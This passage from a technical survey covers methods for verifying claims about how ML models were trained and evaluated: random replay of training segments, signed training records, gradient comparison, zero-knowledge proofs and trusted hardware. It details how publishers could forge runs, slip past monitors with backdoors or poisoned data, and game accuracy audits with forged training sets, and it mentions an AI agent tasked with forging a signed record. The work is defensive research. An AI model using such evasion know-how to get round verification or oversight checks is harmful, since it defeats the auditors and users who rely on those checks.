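The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are fabricated. If 5% are fabricated, 59 checks are enough whether the run has a thousand segments or a million, so replay takes a smaller share of the original compute as runs get longer.

The bound offers little protection against a publisher who tampers with only one segment. With 1,000 segments, the verifier would have to replay 950 of them for a 95% chance of including the altered one. A backdoor may need only a few training examples, so random replay is much better at catching publishers who skipped much of the training than those who inserted a backdoor.

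Checking segments that seem unusual first can improve the odds of catching falsified steps. Xia and colleagues rank steps by the change in loss and the size of the weight update, both as reported by the publisher. They then replay some of the highest-ranked steps and a random sample of the rest. In fine-tuning runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

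On a smaller model, this approach cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. In a test where none of the skipped updates looked unusual, it took 38% longer than purely random checks with the same target detection rate. The team set the number of checks using the locations of the tampering, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A publisher can also report smooth figures, so the random part of the sample is still necessary.

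### Why statistics missed fabricated runs

SciCheck also has a statistical judge, which looks for signs of cheating without replaying any of the run. The verifier trains a reference model on the same blueprint and records statistics about the gradients at each step. A small neural network learns what normal training looks like and flags steps in the publisher's run that don't fit.

A separate check uses the effective signal, the squared average of a gradient's entries divided by the average of their squares. It works well against one form of tampering, where the publisher reverses the sign of some entries. Reversing a share $f$ of them multiplies the average by about $1-2f$ and leaves the squares unchanged, so the effective signal falls to $(1-2f)^2$ of its normal value. Reversing 30% of the entries reduces it to 16% of normal, well below the judge's limit of 40% of the verifier's own value.

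The team trained 1,620 models in its main experiment. Some runs were honest, and others had reversed gradients, false labels or fabricated segments. The team measured the check's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the check rejected. A perfect check scores 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40 here.

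| Network and task | F1 of the full check | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted when 10% fabricated | F1 of the statistical judge alone, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, particle physics | 0.966 | 0% | 38% | 0.558 |
| Image classifier, cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% | 0.433 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% | 0.609 |

The full check rejected every run with reversed gradients or false labels. It accepted many runs with 10% of the training fabricated, but only 2 to 4% of those with 30% fabricated and none with 50%. The bound for ten checks allows up to 35% of runs with 10% fabricated to pass. The image classifier's pass rate was higher than that, mainly through bad luck, as the draws usually missed the fabricated segments. One run passed because the only fabricated segment drawn was partly genuine and the tolerance was loose.

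Replay accounted for nearly all the successful detection. The simulated forger had filled in the missing training by copying statistics from a genuine part of the run and adding a little noise. The statistical detectors couldn't distinguish these runs from honest ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.56. Better statistics would not solve this problem, because the publisher supplies the numbers and can copy them from an honest run. Recalculating them during replay would at least expose false figures in the segments the verifier checks.

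Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the verifier's reference run. A verifier who relied on replay alone might need only a short run to set the tolerance, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test records forged to pass replay, and their networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

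### Recording and checking every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the work to the publisher's computer. Their software runs alongside training and adds an entry to a signed chain of records at every step. Each entry covers the data used and the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The software also replays about 1% of the steps soon after they happen, choosing them unpredictably after recording their results. A verifier can later check the records without repeating any training.

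Saving all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the software saves a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. Suppose a row has two weights, and the sketch is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch, but a forger can keep it the same by changing both in the right proportion, such as adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 0.6 from the second. If the sketch has $l$ numbers per row, a forger who alters a row has to change at least $l+1$ of its weights to keep the sketch the same.

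The sketch after one step must match the sketch before the next. If the publisher secretly trains the model between two recorded steps, the sketches will almost certainly differ. Undeclared data inside a recorded step is harder to find, because the software can detect it only by replaying that step. At a 1% replay rate, a single bad step has about a 1% chance of being detected, and it takes 299 bad steps for the chance of detecting at least one to reach 95%. In the team's tests, which spread the tampering evenly through training, the software caught nearly all data changes large enough to plant a backdoor.

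The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. A replay directly compares only one randomly chosen weight, so if a forger changes one row of a billion-weight model without altering the sketch, the replay will almost certainly miss the change. Experiments provide better evidence. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to alter a model with 100 million weights while trying to keep its sketch the same, and the sketch still exposed every altered version they report.

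#### Asking whether an example was included

The record also lets a verifier ask about particular passages. For every run of $L$ consecutive tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_L$ in a batch, the software stores a short hash:

$$h=\big(x_1a^{L-1}+x_2a^{L-2}+\cdots+x_L\big)\bmod p$$

where $a$ and $p$ are fixed numbers. The verifier calculates the same hash for a test question and searches the record for it. A match suggests that the question was in the training data. If there is no match and the record is sound, that exact wording wasn't in the recorded run. This is much stronger evidence of absence than a membership inference test on the finished model can give.

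However, the search would miss a paraphrased question, because its hashes would be different. It also covers only the recorded fine-tuning run, so it would find nothing if the publisher started from a base model already trained on the question. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the starting weights. They assume that the publisher can't hide much undeclared information in those weights, which the verifier can't check using the training record.

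#### The protected component

The software is fast enough for fairly large models. On a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two graphics cards, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the software. The smallest model tested had 100 million weights.

This speed depends on trusting a program that runs on the publisher's own machine. The program holds the secret keys that sign the records, and its developers have scrambled its code to make it hard to understand or alter. A publisher who extracts the keys or changes the program can sign a false record that looks genuine. The developers asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. This is only weak evidence that the program would withstand a skilled attacker with more time, and the developers acknowledge that they haven't done a full security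 audit. They also describe a slower version that replaces the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof. SciCheck doesn't need a protected program, because the verifier replays segments on their own machine, but its detection bound holds only if the publisher can't see which segments are drawn before committing the whole run.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Replaying training on a different type of graphics card requires some tolerance for differences in the results, but a loose tolerance makes forgery easier. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to tighten it in *OVIG*. They consider a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company did the work as agreed.

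The verifier replays a segment and gets final weights that differ slightly from the company's. It then calculates a gradient from each set of weights on the same batch of data and compares the gradients entry by entry, rather than measuring the distance between the weights. The differences must stay below a set limit at each of many percentiles. A single total distance can hide a large change to a few entries, but a limit at a high percentile can reveal it. The team set the limits by replaying honest training on ten models of graphics card.

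The team simulated a cheat who nudges the weights towards chosen wrong answers as far as the check allows, and measured how often this succeeded against OVIG and against a distance-based proof-of-learning check. For Qwen3-4B, a language model, the cheat never beat the distance check when checkpoints were one step apart, but succeeded 13% of the time at 100 steps and every time at 2,000. The distance check needs a looser tolerance over longer segments because rounding differences build up even in honest training. The cheat never beat OVIG at any of these lengths. OVIG also caught every case of four simpler forms of cheating, such as dropping a tenth of each batch.

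Longer segments save a lot of storage. For a million-step run that trained 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. Having five verifiers each replay 5% of the segments increased computation by 14.3%, not counting the work of setting the limits.

These success rates apply only to segments that the verifiers replay. The million-step run has 500 segments, of which they would check 25, so a company that tampered with one segment would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. OVIG discourages this partly by making the company pay a deposit, which it loses if any checked segment fails.

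That penalty makes false alarms important. When Su and colleagues reused the limits with different settings, at most 1.1% of honest segments failed. If failures were independent, an honest company with a 1.1% failure rate would fail at least one of 25 checks about 24% of the time. Setting new limits for each job should lower the rate but would take extra work. The team also assumes that most of the verifiers are honest, and its method doesn't cover direct attacks on the optimizer state.

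### Replay without a tolerance

If every computer rounded the same way, an honest replay would match exactly and the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues built training software that makes rounding consistent across computers. It adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of hardware, treats very small numbers identically and calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position. It also keeps the data in the same order no matter how many machines share the work. Adding numbers in a fixed order makes some operations slower.

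They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and released the full training dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare every bit of the result. Replaying the whole run would take one person far too long, so the team wants many volunteers to check different steps.

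Replaying the training steps can prove that the model was trained exactly as declared, but only for the steps that someone honest has checked. If honest volunteers check every step, they will detect even one altered step, which random sampling with a tolerance can't guarantee. The release says that the single hash at the end of the run is the proof, but a publisher could also calculate a hash for a false record.

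### What a sound record leaves unproved

Even a perfect replay shows only that a particular procedure, applied to particular files, produced the model, not where the files came from. A publisher could scrape pirated books, name the folder "licensed books" and train on it exactly as declared. The hashes would match and every replayed segment would pass. Replay also wouldn't detect text copied from another company's model and presented as human writing.

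For a public dataset, the verifier can compare the hashes with those of the copy its owner released. A private dataset needs other evidence, such as licences, purchase records or signed statements from the suppliers. An attestation can tie such a statement to the dataset's hash, but the supplier could still be lying or mistaken.

Replay can't show whether the labels are true either. SciCheck caught every run with false labels because the verifier had the correct labels in the blueprint's dataset. If the publisher had put the false labels in that dataset, the replay would have used them too, and the results would have matched. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their system's aims because harmful data that a publisher has openly committed to is part of the agreed computation.

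To test the labels, the verifier has to check them against reality, which could mean having an expert relabel a random sample without seeing the publisher's answers. The replay bound also applies here, so if 1% of the labels are false, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding a false label doesn't show deception, because people often mislabel examples by accident or disagree about hard cases. A sample of this size would probably miss a few dozen poisoned examples among millions, so a verifier worried about a backdoor would still need to search the data for suspicious patterns and test the finished model.

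## Proving claims with cryptography or trusted hardware

Most of the checks described so far need the model's weights or training records. A company that sells access to its model usually keeps both secret, so outsiders have to trust its claims about accuracy and training data. The company could instead prove these claims without revealing the weights or records, either with cryptography or by running the test on a chip that signs the result.

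### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without showing them. The publisher combines the weights $W$ with a secret random number $\rho$ and publishes a short value:

$$c=\text{Commit}(W;\rho)$$

This value reveals nothing about the weights, and the publisher can't later find different weights that match it. An ordinary hash also commits the publisher to the weights but hides them less well. If the secret model were an exact copy of a public one, anyone could discover this by hashing the public file and comparing the two hashes.

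A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else about them. The statement could be, for example, that the weights committed to in $c$ give answer $y$ to question $x$. A publisher can always produce a valid proof of a true statement but has almost no chance of producing one for a false statement.

To build the proof, software turns the model's calculations into equations. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the sumcheck protocol verifies a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round, the publisher sends a short polynomial, such as $3r^2+2r+5$, and the verifier picks a random value for $r$. A publisher who claimed a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials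 of this kind agree for at most two values of $r$, and the verifier chooses from an enormous range, so the error almost certainly carries over to the next round. After the last round, the verifier compares one value with the committed data and rejects the claim if they don't match.

### A proof of accuracy

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that proves a benchmark score for a secret model:

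1. Software converts the model into equations, and the publisher releases a hash of the weights.
2. The publisher runs the model on every test question and saves the answers.
3. For each answer, the publisher creates a proof that the weights with that hash produce it.
4. The publisher releases all the proofs, so that anyone can count the correct answers, or one further proof that every answer is valid and the total is right.

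Releasing every answer lets outsiders look for other problems, such as a face-recognition model that makes more mistakes with some groups of people. But a rival could use the answers for distillation. Releasing only the total avoids that risk.

A customer can later challenge the publisher to prove that an answer from the paid service came from the same weights. The service doesn't have to prove every answer in advance, because it can build a proof afterwards from the saved input and output.

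A successful challenge shows that the committed weights give that answer, but not that the service used those weights to produce it. If the service always runs a cheaper model that agrees with the committed one on 90% of inputs, only one random challenge in ten would fail on average, so the customer would need 29 challenges for a 95% chance of catching the substitution.

The system was slow for language models. Proving one answer took 0.3 seconds for a tiny network that recognizes handwritten digits, but 46 minutes per token for a language model with only 250,000 weights. If that model wrote 100 tokens for each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, proving all of its output would take one machine about 17 months, though many machines could share the work.

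### Measuring accuracy inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside. The chip holds a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. It uses this key to sign a statement that includes a hash of the program it loaded, so a remote verifier can tell which program produced a result.

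*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted hardware to produce model cards that a verifier can check. A short program, the measurer, runs inside the hardware's protected area. To certify accuracy, it reads the model and the test set, hashes both, runs the test and has the chip sign the two hashes together with the score. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurer is an approved one and that the test set's hash is the expected one.

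A different measurer can certify a property of a dataset, such as the ratio of men to women, or that a particular training run produced the model. The verifier can link these statements through their hashes. If measurers certify that half the people in file A are women and that training on file A produced model B, the verifier can conclude that model B was trained on a dataset in which half the people are women.

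Laminator's hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time an accuracy test took, and about 0.4% to 2% to the time for measuring a dataset. The baseline was the same work running inside the protected area, so these figures exclude any slowdown from running there. The largest model had only 14.7 million weights, and testing it on 11,853 small photographs took 22 minutes on an ordinary processor.

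Having the chip sign each answer is relatively slow. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to produce an answer, and attesting to it took another 30. When the chip instead certified a software key once and that key signed all the answers, the extra time fell to about 0.9 milliseconds.

*PAL*M* (2026) reports that Laminator does not scale to large language models. It uses newer Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 graphics card to extend the approach to these models.

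### What proofs cost in 2026

Cryptographic proofs have become much faster. For zkLLM, an earlier system for language models, Xia and colleagues give a time of just over 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

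| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The times come from different hardware, and the proofs cover different statements. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the given text. This is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a long reply. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, including any random choices and the decision to stop. But each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal those of a closed model. Sable is therefore meant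 for models whose weights are already public, where it saves the verifier from running the model.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text itself and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving the answers to 1,000 benchmark questions would cost about $64 if each answer were that long.

Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between computers. For the model with 32 billion weights, Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, Sable's whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. A publisher who proves a score for the whole-number version should serve that version or say how much it differs from the original.

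Faster proofs give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM at 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B and presents an alternative that takes milliseconds. In the alternative, the service commits to all the values inside the network, and the verifier checks the calculations along a randomly chosen path from output to input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that this kind of check works well against a service that runs a different model. It is not yet known whether it can stop a service that invents the internal values. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

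### What the verifier has to trust

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the publisher's computer, but the software that turns the model into equations must be correct. These equations use arithmetic that wraps around, just as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Without limits on the size of each number, a false calculation could satisfy them. South and colleagues' system also needs a setup file made from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs.

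A verifier who uses trusted hardware relies on the manufacturer, the measurer program and the chip's ability to protect its signing key. Someone who extracts the key can sign any score for any model without running a test. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked key would break the guarantee, but leave the problem to the manufacturers. Allen and colleagues describe side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing, as a recurring weakness of this hardware.

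Since 2025, researchers have also published physical attacks that extract secrets by tapping a machine's memory connections. Manufacturers have generally replied that their products are not designed to resist someone with physical access. This limitation is serious here because the publisher may own the machine. A verifier can reduce the risk by requiring the test to run in a data centre that the publisher doesn't control.

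### Claims about training data

Four methods for proving claims about data or training guarantee quite different things:

| Method | What a valid result guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The publisher knows a dataset that matches the commitment, and the stated training procedure turns it into the committed model | Where the dataset came from and whether its labels are true |
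| zkLLMPoT | The committed model performs as well as claimed on inputs that the auditor chose | Which data trained the model |
| ZKPROV | The answer came from a committed model tied to a dataset that an authority signed | The individual training steps, and what else the model learned from |
| Laminator's dataset statement | Approved code measured the stated property in a particular file | Whether that file trained the model, unless a second statement links them |

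The definition in the first row follows *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to models made of decision trees. Unlike replaying saved checkpoints, this kind of proof can cover every step and keep the data secret. Neither method can show where the data came from.

Proving every training step is still very slow. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years, for an image classifier called VGG-11. Proving LoRA fine-tuning is more practical because only the small adapter changes. Xia and colleagues list proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for a system called VeriLoRA, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours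 to prove, and the proof would not cover the base model's training data.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how well the finished model performs, so the proving work doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token input. PoT stands for "proof of training", but the method offers no evidence about where the model's abilities came from.

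In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) give the example of a doctor asking about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients, where the answer should come from a model trained on that hospital's approved records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and the publisher commits to the model's weights. Each answer comes with a proof that links it to the signed description and the committed weights. Creating the proof takes less than a second.

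Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its present state without exposure to the approved data. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the model was trained on *only* approved data. A language model fine-tuned on hospital records still contains whatever its base model learned from the web.

### A certified model that failed on new data

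The strongest criticism of these certificates is that a model can pass a sound proof of accuracy and still be useless. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models that scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source.

They give the example of an insurer that wants to reject nearly every claim but has to pass an accuracy audit. If the insurer sees the audit cases before committing to a model, it can forge a training set:

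1. It includes every audit case with the correct decision.
2. For each feature of each case, such as the patient's age, it adds two near-copies, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. It labels both "reject".
3. It trains a decision tree on this data in the normal way, until every branch ends in cases with the same label.

The finished tree gets every audit case right, but it approves a new claim only if the claim is almost identical to one of the approved audit cases. A proof of training wouldn't expose the trick, because the insurer did train the model on the data it committed to.

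Luck and colleagues tested a version of this attack on six public datasets, usually with 1,000 audit cases. Their forged labels were the opposite of the correct ones, so accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The attack also worked when the publisher knew only part of the audit set. Adding extra copies of the audit cases to the training data made the two sets appear alike in standard statistical tests.

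The same method also worked against fairness audits. A model could approve men and women at nearly equal rates during the audit, then decide almost entirely by sex afterwards. Most of the experiments used decision trees, but early results suggest that the method also works on neural networks. The attack resembles ordinary contamination, except that the publisher also controls how the model behaves on everything outside the test.

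The cryptography works as intended in all of these cases. The problem is in the definition of what the proof has to establish. For a model $h$ and an audit set $S$ of $n$ cases, the proof shows that the measured error is below a limit $t$:

$$\hat\ell_S(h)=\frac{\text{number of mistakes on }S}{n}\le t$$

The auditor wants to know about the error on new cases from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

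$$\ell(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x)\ne y\big]\le t$$

The first statement is good evidence for the second only if the publisher chose the model without knowing $S$. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes and found that three were vulnerable. Three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, as their designers suggest. South and colleagues' proofs have the same weakness when the benchmark is public. Trusted hardware doesn't fix it either, since Laminator would correctly measure the forged model's accuracy and sign the result.

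### Drawing the test after the commitment

Luck and colleagues' repair changes the order of events. The publisher first commits to the model. The auditor then draws a fresh random sample of $n$ cases, and the publisher proves that the committed model's error on them is at most $t+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a margin for bad luck. The chance of failing a model whose true error is within $t$, or of passing one whose true error is above $t+2\delta$, is at most

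$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

Suppose the publisher claims 95% accuracy, so the claimed error rate $t$ is 5%. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7%. A model with a true accuracy below 91% has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. Halving the margin would take 40,000 cases.

The formula is cautious because it has to hold for any error rate. The earlier sample-size calculation for fresh benchmark questions suggests that about 1,500 cases would distinguish 95% from 91% with the same reliability. At FlashProve's reported speed, even 10,000 one-token answers would take about 26 hours to prove on one graphics card. For many audits, finding enough fresh questions may be harder than producing the proofs.

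The auditor can't safely reuse the questions, because the publisher sees them during the audit and could train the next model on them. The sample also has to resemble the cases users will bring, since an insurance model that passes an audit on last year's claims may do badly on this year's. A random sample will almost never contain a backdoor's trigger.

The repair doesn't extend easily to claims about training, because the publisher supplies the training data. For example, a publisher can weaken a certified privacy guarantee by including several copies of one person's record, since the guarantee assumes each person appears once. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so duplicates would be visible, but they haven't built such a system.

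### Certifying a model through its sharpness

Tan and colleagues propose a certificate that needs no test questions. It relies on sharpness, which measures how much a model's loss $L$ on its training data can rise if somebody changes the weights $w$ slightly:

$$\text{sharpness}=\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\big[L(w+\epsilon)-L(w)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data, but a single measurement can make a model look stable only because the test changed its weights in a harmless direction. Tan and colleagues therefore change the weights repeatedly, using a new random batch of training examples each time, and record how much the sharpness fluctuates. They call this measure directional sharpness, and a low value suggests the model will do well on new data.

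In experiments, directional sharpness predicted performance on new data better than earlier sharpness measures. It also flagged overfitted and backdoored models that ordinary accuracy tests missed. A zero-knowledge proof of VGG-11's directional sharpness took 89 minutes, about 1/80,000 of the estimated time for proving the whole training run.

The proof shows only that the publisher calculated directional sharpness correctly. The link between a low value and good performance comes from experiments. The theory shows that a stable model's sharpness stays within limits and that rapidly growing sharpness signals instability. It does not show that every model with a low value will perform well on new data.

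The certificate relies on the training dataset being authentic, meaning that the model's publisher could not have invented or altered it. It therefore isn't meant to detect Luck and colleagues' attack, which begins with a forged training set. Tan and colleagues assume honest training only when a company checks its own model, not when the model comes from an outside publisher.
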